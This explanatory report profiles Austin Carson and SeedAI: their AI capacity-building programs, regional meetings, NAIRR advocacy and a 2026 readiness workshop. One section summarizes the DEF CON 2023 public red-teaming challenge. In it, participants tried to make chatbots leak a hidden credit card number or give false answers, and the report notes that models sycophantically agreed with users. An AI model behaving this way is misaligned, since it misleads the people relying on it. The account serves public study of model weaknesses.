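# Austin Carson, SeedAI and building AI capacity across the United States

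## Why Austin Carson founded SeedAI and how it describes itself

SeedAI is a nonpartisan nonprofit in Washington, DC, that teaches policymakers about artificial intelligence (AI) and tries to spread the skills, equipment and influence that go with it beyond a few coastal technology centers. Austin Carson, a former congressional aide who had set up the chipmaker Nvidia's Washington office, founded it in 2021, about a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT. SeedAI holds regional meetings called AI Across America and hands-on events called Hack the Future, where students and residents test AI models. *AI-Ready America*, SeedAI's report on a workshop it held with about 100 experts in January 2026, also lists educational programs for government staff and officials, and agenda-setting for policy, as part of the organization's work.

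SeedAI's programs and proposals use a few key terms. Capacity-building means giving people and institutions the skills, computing power, data, money and contacts they need to use, build and judge AI. For example, a college gains capacity when it gets a trained instructor, a new course and time on a supercomputer. Compute is shorthand for the chips and data-center time needed to train and run AI models. AI governance covers the laws, standards, tests and institutions that shape how people develop and use AI.

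Red-teaming is the deliberate search for a system's faults, which security specialists have practiced for decades. Wilson (2024), in *Testimony of Denzel Wilson, Grassroots Program Manager, SeedAI*, argued that ordinary people can now find some faults in AI systems without specialist training, because large language models, the systems behind chatbots, take instructions in plain language.

### From Congress to Nvidia

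Carson studied journalism and began on Capitol Hill in communications. In *No, Your Computer Isn't Listening to You*, a spring 2022 episode of the podcast Tech'ed Up, he recalled that his first legislative director grew so tired of hearing about technology that he handed Carson the subject. Carson worked in Congress for about six and a half years, ending as legislative director for Michael McCaul, a Texas Republican who then chaired the House Homeland Security Committee. By then, technology was the only issue Carson handled himself. He also co-founded the Congressional Tech Staff Association and helped lead two congressional technology caucuses, according to *Austin Carson*, a biography from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI.

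He then became executive director of TechFreedom, a think tank on technology policy, where he already showed the interests that later went into SeedAI. While there, he said in a profile for TheBridge, a networking group for people in technology and politics, that Washington's lesson for Silicon Valley was "Ignore large chunks of the population at your peril." Carson (2025), in *How Policy Changes are Effectively Implemented within the US Government*, says he first worked on language models in about 2017, when he began looking for a way to get the defense establishment to study their risks. Few people in Congress understood the question at the time.

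Around this time Carson was planning a project he later described as not unlike SeedAI. A mentor suggested he talk to Nvidia about it, and Nvidia offered him a job instead. He stayed three and a half years and built the company's government affairs office in Washington. Most of the world's AI training runs on Nvidia's chips (Carson put the share at 80 to 90 percent in 2022), so he could see what other companies were building and where the money was going.

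### The University of Florida project

The project that turned the earlier idea into a plan began with Chris Malachowsky, a co-founder of Nvidia and University of Florida alumnus who wanted to give the university something other than a building. In July 2020 the university and Nvidia announced a $70 million partnership. University of Florida's *UF announces $70 million artificial intelligence partnership with NVIDIA* (2020) lists $25 million from Malachowsky, $25 million from Nvidia in hardware, software, training and services, and $20 million from the university.

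On the podcast, Carson loosely recalled a gift of "like 70 or a hundred million dollars or something" from Nvidia and perhaps Malachowsky. The gift was $50 million, and the university's share brought the total to $70 million. Glover, writing as the university's provost, did describe a $100 million partnership in *University of Florida to Implement Artificial Intelligence Across Curriculum*, but the announcement is the better source because it itemizes the contributions.

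The hardware upgraded HiPerGator, a supercomputer the university already owned, with 1,120 Nvidia processors. Their combined speed was 700 petaflops, or 700 million billion calculations a second. In *University of Florida, NVIDIA to Build Fastest AI Supercomputer in Academia*, an article on Nvidia's own blog, Caulfield expected the machine to be running by early 2021.

Carson was more interested in what the project needed besides the computer. He said on the podcast that it needed a large body of data, which in Florida meant health records and the legal agreements to use them securely. It also needed researchers and teachers, and the university committed to hiring 100 more AI faculty and bringing AI into every discipline. Finally, it needed partnerships with nearby institutions that had less money, and a curriculum they could use.

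That last part, extending the teaching, took longer and depended on winning separate grants. The University of Florida's *UF's Partnerships with Educational Institutions* (2022) describes a three-year, $1.4 million grant from the National Science Foundation (NSF), the federal agency that funds basic research, for joint work with Florida A&M, a historically Black university. Miami Dade College won $1 million from the NSF to write AI courses with Florida faculty. The courses began in fall 2022, and the college now offers a for-credit certificate in AI. Palm Beach State College and the university received another $1 million in federal money to train teachers and write course material. The three awards total $3.4 million, about a twentieth of the original partnership, so extending the teaching cost little compared with building the center.

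In an October 2022 talk, which the public-affairs software company Quorum published as *Building AI Across America* (2022), Carson said the project had pushed aside misconceptions about the "inevitability" of AI development happening in some places and not in others. He had met near-nihilistic pessimism about including a wide range of institutions, and he saw the project as a counterexample.

The strength of this case is debatable. University of Florida's *Fully Engaged with AI* reports that 14,000 students a year enroll in AI courses and that more than 300 faculty focus on AI, so the university built a large teaching program outside the established hubs. But these figures don't show whether graduates went into AI work or stayed in the state, which Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, had presented as one of the attractions.

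Malachowsky called the partnership "replicable," and McCaul, Carson's former boss, praised it as "a model for building an AI economy for all Americans." But Florida began with a major research university, a working supercomputer and an alumnus who had co-founded the leading AI chip company. Carson knew this, and joked on the podcast that the news had led other people to ask for a free giant computer, and that they should understand it came from Malachowsky. A poorer region would have to assemble the same components from several sources, and SeedAI originally planned to help regions do this.

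### Carson's reasons

Carson wanted to make the Florida approach a public policy priority, and he decided that a company was the wrong place to do that. The work needed public and private partners and had to look balanced to all of them, which would be hard for Nvidia because it sells the computers. He named the new organization after its method. The components that Florida had combined would make up a "seed," which SeedAI would adapt to each community's strengths and worries, and a local AI economy would grow from it.

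His fullest statement of motive came two years later, in testimony for one of the AI Insight Forums that Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer convened in 2023. In *Written Comments*, Carson wrote that he founded SeedAI because he saw early how much AI could change and feared that its benefits "would be concentrated in the hands of a few," as in earlier technological revolutions. He added that a handful of companies, mostly in Silicon Valley, employed much of the talent, while many capable researchers and entrepreneurs elsewhere lacked the basic equipment to test an idea. Carson did not name the earlier revolutions or give figures on how their gains were shared, so the historical comparison is more a premise than a finding. His claim about where AI companies and their staff are located is easier to accept.

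SeedAI made a second argument in a short film that Carson showed during the 2022 talk. The narrator said that AI reflects the people who make it, so a narrow group of makers may produce technology that harms people who do not look, act or sound like them. In the film, SeedAI also argued that rising costs were shutting out small players and public investment, and proposed local investment as the remedy.

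Carson made a more careful version of the argument on the podcast, where he said that bias in training data has more to do with bias in society than with whoever writes the code. On this account, a homogeneous group of developers lacks knowledge of how a product could go wrong for other people. In the 2022 talk he gave himself as an example, saying he had failed to consider perhaps 20 to 40 percent of the concerns that others raised. That figure is only an impression, but the example makes his argument more precise. It supports bringing more people into the design and testing of AI, and gives much weaker support to programs that only teach people to use finished products. Wilson made the same distinction before the Senate in 2024, when he said that access to the latest technology was not enough and that Americans needed the tools to take part in developing it.

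Carson also had an economic reason. By 2022 language models could already write computer code, and he expected that people who had never learned to program would soon be able to build software by describing it. He compared this opportunity to China's "mobile-first" generation, when phones brought a new class of people into the digital economy. He thought the United States could have an "AI-first" generation if enough people were ready when the tools became easy to use. He also argued that the staff of technology companies, himself included, can think of only so many uses for them.

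### When SeedAI began

The best date for SeedAI's launch is October 2021, which TheBridge gives in its profile of Carson. This fits what he told the Quorum audience in October 2022, that he had founded SeedAI "about a year ago." It also fits his 2025 talk, where he placed the start a year before ChatGPT, which appeared at the end of November 2022. He left Nvidia at the end of 2021.

SeedAI's first federal tax return, available through Civic Intelligence's *Seedai Inc*, also gives 2021 as the year of formation and lists Washington as the legal home. The Internal Revenue Service recognized the organization as tax-exempt in June 2022, according to Holdings' *Seedai Inc*. That directory entry gives 2022 as the year SeedAI was established, probably because it uses the ruling date as the founding date.

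SeedAI was very small at first. Its 2021 tax return lists no employees, $70,000 in contributions and a launch event that brought in $50,000 before costs. Its three board members were Carson, Shane Tews as treasurer, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, as secretary. Carson recalled in 2025 that people in Washington had thought a nonprofit for AI alone was oddly narrow and asked why he did not start one for technology in general. He replied that AI was the entire future of computing, and a year later, after ChatGPT came out, he no longer had to explain the focus on AI.

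### How the self-description changed

SeedAI has described its purpose in several ways since then.

| Date | Occasion | SeedAI's wording | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | First tax return, signed August 2022 | "build a more diverse AI workforce" | Civic Intelligence |
| October 2022 | Film shown at a talk | "focusing on underserved people and regions" | Quorum |
| 2023 | Senate forum | "democratize access to AI technologies and job opportunities" | Carson |
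| September 2024 | Senate hearing | "the forefront of artificial intelligence policy and governance" | Wilson |
| 2024 | Tax return | "broad participation in AI development and governance across America" | Civic Intelligence |
| January 2026 | Workshop report | "focused on national AI readiness" | SeedAI |

Through 2023, SeedAI usually described itself by naming a disadvantage it meant to correct. SXSW's *Inkling obo SeedAI*, a profile for the 2023 technology and culture festival in Austin, Texas, gives its goal as addressing "inequity in access to technology, funding, and education." In 2024 SeedAI began naming all Americans as the beneficiaries and put more emphasis on policy and governance. Its formal mission from that year is to lay a foundation for broad participation by building regional AI capacity and encouraging community engagement. By 2026 its short description named no particular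 group or region.

SeedAI's early descriptions of its work gave national leadership less emphasis. In his 2023 statement, Carson said wider access would create a fairer society and a stronger workforce, which would help the United States keep its lead. Wilson repeated the passage almost word for word a year later. Labocine's *SeedAI*, a more recent, undated profile, lists "advancing U.S. leadership on the world stage" alongside meeting the needs of communities as something SeedAI works for directly. The profile also links the name SeedAI to the mission of broad participation in AI development and governance, whereas Carson's 2022 explanation of the name was about computers, data, teachers and partnerships.

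Carson also began to emphasize science. In a 2025 podcast listed on Play Podcasts, he discussed the American Science Acceleration Project, a congressional plan to make US research ten times faster by 2030. In *The Path to Enduring AI Leadership*, an interview with the data-center company Compass Datacenters, he called for "a new era of discovery" and argued that the country would win internationally through the talent of people well beyond a few coastal hubs. He also rejected the idea that winning means beating China, and said that even the most advanced AI would fail if it did not meet real needs.

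The wording differs partly because a film about community projects and a report for a federal science agency have different audiences. The underlying concern has changed less. According to the 2026 workshop report, without deliberate design the benefits of AI will go to those already best placed to get them. Carson made a similar point to the Senate in 2023. The program for the October 2026 meeting in Birmingham, Alabama, on SeedAI's *AI Across America* site, has the state's "AI readiness" as its theme but includes the older question of who gets to use Alabama's computing infrastructure.

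## Local programs for AI skills and public participation

SeedAI began its local work with the AI Across America meetings and added Hack the Future in 2023. It later gave small grants to colleges and joined larger projects led by other organizations. Most of the published figures come from SeedAI or its partners and are counts of events, people and dollars. The sources found for this report include no outside evaluation of these programs and no study that followed participants to see whether they gained skills or found work in AI.

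### AI Across America

In its first year, AI Across America was a joint project of SeedAI and the Congressional AI Caucus. Carson told the Senate in 2023 that the project had held forums in Palo Alto, Chicago, Houston and Washington. In the 2022 talk that Quorum published, he said the kickoff at Stanford brought together government officials, company staff, policy analysts, students and startups. Speakers explained the federal programs that might pay for local AI work, including a new technology directorate at the NSF. SeedAI wanted each community to have a plan that officials, companies and nonprofits could act on.

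The first two meetings were at Stanford and on Chicago's South Side. At Stanford, Carson wanted to know how the technology industry had gone wrong on inclusion and what anyone had done about it. On the South Side, he wanted to hear about residents' experience, what already worked there, and what outsiders wrongly assumed. Some of the results he hoped for were small. For example, he said the oil company Shell was using AI to predict when equipment would need repair, and some community-college students doing the same kind of work only needed an introduction. He didn't say whether the two had teamed up. Neither his talk nor his Senate statement included attendance figures for the forums.

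The 2026 meetings focus more on state institutions. SeedAI had seven partners for the October 14 meeting in Birmingham: two campuses of the University of Alabama, a teaching center at Auburn University, the state's economic development partnership, the business incubator Innovation Depot, and two local AI groups. People registered online for the one-day meeting at Innovation Depot, with five panels and a lunch.

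The first panel was about turning research money into economic benefit, with research chiefs from the University of Alabama, Alabama A&M University and the HudsonAlpha biotechnology institute. Carson was to moderate the second, on using AI to speed up research. For the third, on governance, SeedAI invited state representatives Mike Shaw and Ben Robbins and Alabama's chief AI officer, Aaron Wright. Their subjects included the state's Technology Quality Assurance Board and a city task force in Huntsville. The fourth panel covered who can use Alabama's computers and what communities get from new data centers. It included two university computing directors, a vice president of the utility Alabama Power and the head of a county chamber of commerce. The last panel, on attracting and keeping AI companies, included the workforce chief of the state's community colleges.

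Half of the 16 panelists came from universities or research institutes and three from state government, a sensible group for a discussion of budgets and infrastructure. But the program listed no students or residents' group, even for the panel on what communities get, so it differed somewhat from the approach Carson described in Chicago. The program was only a plan for the day, and no attendance figures or conclusions have been found.

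The Baton Rouge event is better documented because a local reporter covered it. Gustavo (2026) reported for the technology news site Technical.ly that residents could attend free sessions at Louisiana State University's College of Engineering on May 11. Attendees discussed what was and wasn't working locally and what policymakers could learn from it. Stuart Styron, SeedAI's director of strategic initiatives, said people were "choosing to stay in communities in Louisiana to build things" and that SeedAI wanted to understand why. The sessions were therefore partly research for SeedAI's policy work.

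Baton Rouge AI, a local group already planning ten events of its own, cited SeedAI's interest to potential partners as a sign of momentum. It told them that Louisiana had "the pieces" but lacked the energy to connect them. The group modeled itself on Birmingham AI, which had more than 800 participants a month and became a SeedAI partner in October. In both cities SeedAI joined networks that others had built, which probably makes a one-day meeting more useful than it would be in a place with no local group.

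The Atlanta meeting also took place, and an academic who attended describes it in an undated Medievalitas post, *AI Across America (in Georgia)*. SeedAI held the meeting with Georgia Tech and the business software company Workday to discuss skills-based hiring, in which employers look at what applicants can do instead of which degrees they hold. The guests included large employers, state officials and universities. The writer found the discussion fascinating but thought it sometimes leaned too far toward speeding up AI.

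SeedAI planned a meeting in Nashville on May 18, 2026, with partners including JPMorgan Chase, the University of Tennessee and Vanderbilt University's AI Law Lab. The agenda covered health-care AI and the first six months of Tennessee's AI plan, but no account of the meeting has been found. The series' website also lists Oxford and Salt Lake City, but there is no date or confirmation for either. The news company Axios has a separate series also called AI Across America, with a Salt Lake City event scheduled for May 19, 2026, so the two are easy to confuse.

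### Hack the Future and the DEF CON challenge

Hack the Future grew out of a plan to let the public test chatbots at DEF CON, a large hacker convention in Las Vegas. AI Village, a group that runs AI security events there, had been working on it since 2022. AI Village's organizer recalls in the group's *Generative Red Team Recap* that the release of ChatGPT nearly ended the project. People were publicizing chatbots' failures without warning the companies first, and the companies' lawyers and communications staff thought AI Village wanted to do the same. By the end of January 2023, the group had decided to cancel. Then the organizer met Carson at Hackers on the Hill, and Carson said he would get it done. The organizer later gave Carson the most credit for the DEF CON event.

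They first tried the idea in March 2023 at South by Southwest (SXSW) in Austin, where thirty students from Houston Community College tested an openly available model. A software bug prevented grading, so the pilot mainly showed that students could follow the tasks and enjoyed them. It was more useful politically. McCaul, Carson's former boss, attended, as did an official from the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. That office liked the event and backed the larger one, and the AI companies became much more interested.

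A second pilot, at Howard University in Washington, tested the grading. Wilson dated it to June 2023, while AI Village gives July 18. The models produced about 10,000 responses in an hour, and students submitted a few hundred of them as failures. The organizers needed about one grader for every five participants. The AI Village organizer lacked the cultural background to judge several submissions and concluded that more than one person should decide final grades. This matters for SeedAI's approach because testers from many backgrounds are less useful if the graders all share one background.

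AI Village, SeedAI and the testing nonprofit Humane Intelligence ran the DEF CON challenge that followed in August 2023. In *Red-Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks*, written for the White House, Mislove (2023) described it as the first public event of its kind. Wilson named seven companies that gave participants access to their models: Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Hugging Face, Nvidia, OpenAI and Stability AI. The organizers' press release, Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*, also includes Meta, which signed up late. Meta brings the total to eight, which matches the number of models in the published findings.

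Carson's part was to bring in community groups and raise money for students to attend. SeedAI, Houston Community College and Black Tech Street, a group that promotes technology in Tulsa's historically Black Greenwood district, brought 220 students and entrepreneurs, about a tenth of all participants.

Each session lasted fifty minutes, according to the headline of CyberScoop's *Fifty minutes to hack ChatGPT*. Participants chose from 21 tasks, each of which involved making a model fail in a particular way, such as getting basic math wrong or making a false claim about the law. They did not know which company had made the model. When they thought they had succeeded, they submitted the conversation for grading.

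The organizers' slides of initial data, titled *Generative Red Team Challenge*, show that 2,244 people held 17,469 conversations over two and a half days. They submitted 6,384 of these, and the graders accepted 2,702, or 42 percent. The slides list the acceptance rate as 45.39 percent, with no explanation for the difference.

The organizers published their findings in 2024, and the security website OODA Loop reprinted the summary that year as *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge*. The most important finding for ordinary users was that people can get false answers without trying to. Someone who mentions personal views or details in a normal conversation may lead a chatbot to agree with them when it should correct them. The organizers also found that the models usually matched an aggressive user's tone, and in a few cases calmed things down, but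 did not push the user toward more extreme positions. The report's writers included staff from Cohere and Google, which both had models in the test, but they said they had done the analysis independently.

### What volunteer testers can show

An accepted submission proves that a model can fail in a certain way, but not how often it does so in ordinary use. The participants were trying to cause failures, they picked their own tasks, and most had chosen to attend a hacker convention. The 42 percent acceptance rate therefore depends on their skill and which tasks they chose, as well as on the models. ITPro Today's *Hackers Competed to Uncover AI Chatbots' Weaknesses. Here's What They Found* also said that the findings could not establish how common such problems are.

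Readers also can't use the data to rank the companies, because the organizers had removed the companies' names and the systems were not equivalent. Some companies supplied research models with little safety training, while others supplied products with extra layers of protection.

SeedAI's main reason for public testing was that people from more backgrounds would find more kinds of harm. The participants' choices limited how well DEF CON could test this idea. Two puzzle-like tasks, finding a hidden credit card number and producing bad math, took up 23 percent of all conversations. Three tasks that depended more on participants' own knowledge took up only 5 percent. They covered differences between languages, false information about citizens' rights, and inconsistent treatment of minority groups. The two tasks on demographic bias and stereotypes drew more conversations than those three, about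 1,500 in total.

Individual examples give the argument more support. CyberScoop described how Carlos Moreno, a participant from Oklahoma, tested how students there might use chatbots in disputes over the teaching of history, which a recent state law restricts. A company's own testers could easily have missed that question. *Reality Check* (Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) likewise predicts that the public will notice failures across cultures and languages that experts would not think of. Chowdhury founded Humane Intelligence, so this is partly an organizer's view. A stronger test, which the DEF CON challenge did not run, would give the same models to a company's usual testers and to a more varied group, and compare what they found.

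Outside researchers were more cautious about what such events can do. Staff from the research institute Data & Society attended DEF CON and concluded in *Recommendations for Using Red Teaming for AI Accountability* (2023) that red-teaming is good at finding specific weaknesses but cannot show whether a system is safe overall. Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues asked whether the public was "an object being secured, or a resource being used" in *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, which drew on 26 interviews and observation at three public events.

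That question applies to DEF CON, where volunteers produced test data for some of the world's richest companies. In return, participants got access to the models, and the top three won Nvidia graphics processors worth $4,500 each. According to KQED, the companies said they would use the data to make their systems safer, but the organizers' summary of the findings does not mention any fixes.

*Red-Teaming for Public Interest AI*, the MacArthur Foundation's short account of the study by Singh and colleagues, concludes that red-teaming works better on systems still in development than on finished ones, and that it can teach people about the limits of AI. Most of the DEF CON models already existed as products or research systems, so education is probably the strongest justification for SeedAI's work there. But no one has published a before-and-after test of what the students learned.

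### Public testing after 2023

SeedAI next planned a Hack the Future event in Greenwood for October 26 and 27, 2023. *SeedAI's "Hack the Future" Series*, a press release reposted by JotUp, predicted that more than 300 community members would attend. Carson had told the Senate that the event would combine testing with a search for uses of AI in Black life, and would introduce people with promising ideas to local funders. Wilson later listed Greenwood among the completed events but did not say whether any idea had received money.

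By September 2024 SeedAI had held nine Hack the Future events, including ones in Cleveland and Atlanta, and Wilson said they had reached more than 250 students. That total may not include the group that went to DEF CON, in which case the other eight events averaged about 30 students each.

The tenth event, sponsored by T-Mobile and Google, was at the University of Houston on October 11, 2024. More than 80 people used a new testing platform that SeedAI had designed with the software firm AE Studio. AE Studio says in *Behind the scenes at Hack the Future* that participants found hundreds of possible weaknesses and that almost everyone wanted to do more. The firm gives no survey results and was promoting its own product.

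Salt Lake Chamber's *Utah AI Summit* announced a Hack the Future event for entrepreneurs, executives and officials at Utah Valley University on May 22 and 23, 2025. It was to begin with a testing exercise, but most of the program was about solving business and government problems and turning the results into policy. TechBuzz (2025), a Utah news site, described a SeedAI workshop planned for December 1 in Salt Lake City. Tickets cost $30, and five companies would get advice on stage about using AI in their work. Both sources are advance notices and don't confirm that the events took place. The plans suggest that SeedAI was moving from testing models with students to helping organizations adopt AI. No SeedAI public testing event in 2026 has turned up.

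Other groups continued the DEF CON work and made it more rigorous. At the 2024 convention, 495 participants wrote 200 reports of flaws in a single model, according to *To Err is AI* (2024). One bad answer was no longer enough, according to *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming* (2024) from Georgetown University's CSET. Participants had to show that their input was statistically likely to produce bad output, which dealt with one weakness of the 2023 data.

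Humane Intelligence took public testing to governments. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) describes a fall 2024 exercise with the US standards agency that was open to any adult living in the country. It enrolled 457 people, and two teams drawn from the 30 highest scorers then tested office software in person. Kennedy and colleagues, several of whom work for Humane Intelligence, see this as a model that most countries could copy. Singapore held a challenge covering nine countries in late 2024, and its media regulator, IMDA, ran a second in 2026. Public red-teaming has continued, but SeedAI no longer appears to be one of its main organizers.

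### Microgrants, community colleges and the Tulsa hub

SeedAI also gave grants directly to students and student clubs at community colleges, historically Black colleges and other institutions that serve minority students. By September 2024 it had distributed more than $90,000 across nine institutions, about a tenth of the NSF grant that Miami Dade College had won for its AI courses. Wilson did not say how the students spent the money. He told senators that the grants were not a long-term solution and that SeedAI was shifting its efforts toward national consortia, though it would keep working on the grants. No later total has turned up, so it is unclear whether SeedAI still makes them.

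The most important of these consortia is the National Applied Artificial Intelligence Consortium, which Miami Dade leads with Houston Community College and the Maricopa County colleges in Arizona. SeedAI's role in starting it is uncertain. In 2023 Carson listed "creating" a consortium of the same three colleges among SeedAI's activities, but a year later Wilson said that Miami Dade had launched it and that SeedAI was a partner. Wilson's description is safer, although SeedAI may have helped bring the colleges together, and all three received microgrants in 2024. The consortium aims to train people to apply AI, because Wilson thought research would make little difference where nobody could use it. Neither Carson nor Wilson said how many students it had taught.

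In Tulsa, SeedAI supports a technology hub for autonomous systems that won $51 million from the US Economic Development Administration. The award was for the hub as a whole, not for SeedAI. SeedAI agreed to work with Black Tech Street on one part of the hub, a program for innovation, research and education. SeedAI's tasks were to give advice, help obtain high-performance computers and organize projects that would benefit the community. Wilson saw Tulsa and the college consortium as the "last mile" of the National AI Research Resource, a planned national system of shared computing and data, because they could put its research to local use. It is unclear how much of the Tulsa work SeedAI has done.

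Wilson's own career shows what he hoped these programs would do for others. He grew up in Kankakee, Illinois, and lost his job in the Houston oil and gas industry during the pandemic. In fall 2020 he joined the AI program at Houston Community College. He became president of the computer science club, won a PepsiCo scholarship and helped start an AI conference. He was the first person in Texas to earn an associate degree in applied AI, and he won a national competition run by Intel. SeedAI hired him in 2023.

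Wilson's story is good evidence that a community college can lead to a career in AI, at least for someone with unusual drive. It is weak evidence about SeedAI's programs, because the college, PepsiCo and Intel had all helped him before he joined. He also saw that training alone would not be enough, since many employers still demanded four years of college from people who already had the skills. He asked the senators to look for ways to end unnecessary degree requirements for entry-level AI jobs.

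## Shared computing and national AI readiness

In the same testimony, Wilson warned senators that "skills alone will only go far." People who have learned to build AI systems still need chips, data and software, and Wilson wanted the country to invest in these as shared infrastructure.

SeedAI has made two main efforts at the national level. It has promoted the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) since at least 2022. In January 2026, it held a workshop on how people outside research and the technology industry could learn to use AI.

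### How the NAIRR would work

The task force Congress created to design the NAIRR published its final report in January 2023. Carson quoted the plan to the Senate that year. It called for "a federated mix of computational and data resources," along with software, user support and testbeds (controlled settings for trying out AI systems). In a federated system, universities, agencies and companies keep running their own machines, but users reach all of them through one portal. For example, a biologist at a small college could use the portal to request time on a supercomputer in another state, a dataset from a federal agency and help from support staff.

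SeedAI hosted a launch event for the task force's report and worked with the task force and the Congressional AI Caucus on what national infrastructure might look like. Carson also mentioned early talks about an "innovation lab" that would demonstrate the idea on a small scale, but there is no sign that it opened.

The task force estimated the cost at $2.6 billion over six years. Carson thought this was probably too low, because generative AI was developing so quickly. Wilson gave the correct figure in the body of his 2024 testimony but closed by asking for "$2.6 billion a year for six years," which would total $15.6 billion.

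Carson wanted Congress to provide the full amount at the start, outside the annual budget process, as the CHIPS and Science Act had done for semiconductors. He said the NAIRR would probably match that law's economic and security benefits dollar for dollar, but he gave no calculation. The uncertainty of annual funding is a better reason to pay up front. The NSF, which runs the pilot, received $8.75 billion for 2026. For 2027, the president requested $4 billion and a House subcommittee proposed $7 billion, according to FABBS's *House Subcommittee Advances FY27 Budget for NSF* (2026). With annual funding, the NAIRR would have to compete with other research for an average of $433 million a year, about 5 percent of the NSF's 2026 budget. But paying up front would commit Congress to six years of funding based on an estimate that Carson himself expected to go out of date.

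### The pilot and the CREATE AI Act

The NSF started a NAIRR pilot in January 2024 with 14 other federal agencies and 28 private partners, including Nvidia, OpenAI and Microsoft. The pilot was set to expire in January 2026, but the NSF is making it permanent (Government Executive, 2026). *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026) announced on September 1 that the San Diego Supercomputer Center would receive $35 million over five years to run a NAIRR operations center with the Texas Advanced Computing Center. The operations center's staff will build the national portal, coordinate the organizations that supply computing and data, and train users.

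In its first two and a half years, the pilot connected about 900 research teams and educators across all 50 states. That total does not show how many came from colleges with little computing of their own, the institutions that SeedAI most wants to help.

The new award averages $7 million a year, less than 2 percent of what the task force recommended. The two amounts are not directly comparable because the award pays for coordination and support, while the task force's budget also covered the resources themselves. The NAIRR therefore still depends on other programs and partners for its computers.

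The pilot began under an executive order from President Biden and kept running after President Trump revoked the order. The CREATE AI Act would give the NAIRR a firmer legal basis. According to ASME's *Senate Reintroduces Bipartisan CREATE AI Act to Codify National AI Research Resource*, the Senate bill would place the NAIRR inside the NSF, and a nongovernmental organization chosen by competition would operate it. Researchers, teachers and students at universities, nonprofits and federal agencies would have access.

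Lawmakers first introduced the bill in July 2023. In September 2024, SeedAI signed a coalition letter urging the House to pass it (available from the software trade association SIIA, 2024). Semafor's *A plan to democratize access to powerful AI tools* reported late that year that some conservatives objected to the cost. The bill got no further than the Senate Commerce Committee.

House members reintroduced the bill in March 2025, and senators did so in April 2026. In a press release from Senator Todd Young's office, *Young, Colleagues Introduce Bill to Advance AI Innovation, Reliability for Americans* (2026), Carson called access to compute, data and tools "major bottlenecks for AI" and urged swift passage. The House Science Committee approved the House version 29 to 0 on June 25, 2026.

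The committee's *H.R. 2385, CREATE AI Act* (2026) also lists SeedAI among the House bill's endorsers. The bill is very different from what Carson asked for in 2023. Federal agencies and companies would donate resources, and Congress would provide no new money, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Senators Renew Their Push to Codify NAIRR*. SeedAI may see the bill as a useful start, since Wilson had called authorizing the NAIRR a "critical first step" and treated funding as a separate need.

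No record of a vote on the CREATE AI Act by the full House or Senate has been found. In late September, News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) reported that Congress was unlikely to do much about AI before the November elections. If the bill does not become law by the end of December, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in the next Congress.

### Would the NAIRR mainly help large companies?

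In 2021, the AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, and Data & Society argued that the NAIRR would mainly serve large technology companies. If the government rented most of the computing from commercial cloud providers, public money would go to those companies and researchers would get used to working on their systems. In the 2022 talk that Quorum published, Carson recalled hearing that the NAIRR would "inherently be captured by a large company" or would support the wrong kinds of research.

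Carson replied that the NAIRR would need a central component, but that regional testbeds paid for through the CHIPS and Science Act could supply most of the computing. One might be in Alabama, for example, and each would need a substantial connection to the people around it. Using regional testbeds would also avoid a battle over a single huge contract like JEDI, the Pentagon cloud-computing deal that Amazon and Microsoft both sought. He acknowledged that people he respected disagreed with him.

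His answer deals with only part of the problem. If public universities ran the regional sites, they could decide who used the computers and for what, but they would still have to buy chips, most likely from Nvidia. Relying on donations would also give companies more influence over what researchers can use. Participants in SeedAI's 2026 workshop described companies that had offered institutions equipment or tools on the condition that they not work with competitors. The House committee did add a requirement that NAIRR resources be interoperable, which could make it easier for researchers to switch suppliers.

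The NSF has since adopted something close to Carson's regional plan. Its $100 million program for state and regional AI infrastructure hubs will expand access to computing and data, and the new operations center will coordinate with the hubs. Universities, governments, companies and philanthropies will take part. The program and the operations center together come to $135 million, about 5 percent of the task force's figure.

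### The AI-Ready America workshop

The NAIRR is mainly for researchers and students, while the AI-Ready America workshop focused more on teachers, farmers, small businesses and local governments. SeedAI held the workshop in Washington on January 29 and 30, 2026, with about 100 experts, some of them online. The NSF gave $100,000 through a grant that began two weeks earlier. The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, a private funder of science, also contributed, but SeedAI has not stated how much.

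Participants came from federal and state government, universities, nonprofits, foundations and companies such as Google and Amazon Web Services. They met in small groups under a rule against attributing remarks to individuals. SeedAI then drew its findings from transcripts, presentations and a survey, and asked some participants and outside experts to review a draft. The final report is undated, but Arkansas officials were using it by April 20.

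The four sessions covered state and local coordination, national efforts, the needs of particular sectors, and AI literacy. The main conclusion was that the United States already has organizations that could spread AI skills, but they lack the staff and training to do it. These include libraries, community colleges, more than 1,000 Small Business Development Centers, and the Cooperative Extension System, through which public universities advise farmers and other residents in nearly every county. SeedAI recommended investing first in the people others turn to for help, such as teachers and business advisers, whom it called "super nodes."

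Participants also favored starting with a local problem. New Mexico State University, for example, worked with cattle farmers and identified a need for location tracking before introducing AI. Other people had started using AI without waiting for their institutions. Mechanics consulted ChatGPT about repairs before their managers knew, and nonprofits used unauthorized tools because they could not afford business licenses. Participants agreed less about regulation. They thought compliance rules designed for large banks were too heavy for community banks but disagreed about how far to loosen rules that also protect people.

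The evidence for these conclusions is uneven. SeedAI wrote that projects that start with a problem "consistently outperform" those that start with technology, but it offered examples and no systematic comparison. It had stronger evidence that existing networks can reach many people. During the pandemic, a federal program spent nearly $10 million on vaccine outreach through 72 land-grant universities and reached 20 million people. But reaching people with health information is different from teaching them to use AI well. Several participants knew the work well but had an interest in the conclusion, because they worked for extension services, small-business centers or teaching groups that would benefit from the recommended funding.

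SeedAI turned the findings into ten principles. Besides building on existing networks, starting with problems and investing in intermediaries, it called for:

- broad access from the outset;
- attention to the whole economy, beyond the technology sector;
- shared definitions of terms such as "AI literacy";
- public-private partnerships built around results, not the number of tools adopted;
- better data infrastructure;
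- regular measurement of who uses AI and who benefits;
- long-term funding from several levels of government, philanthropy and industry.

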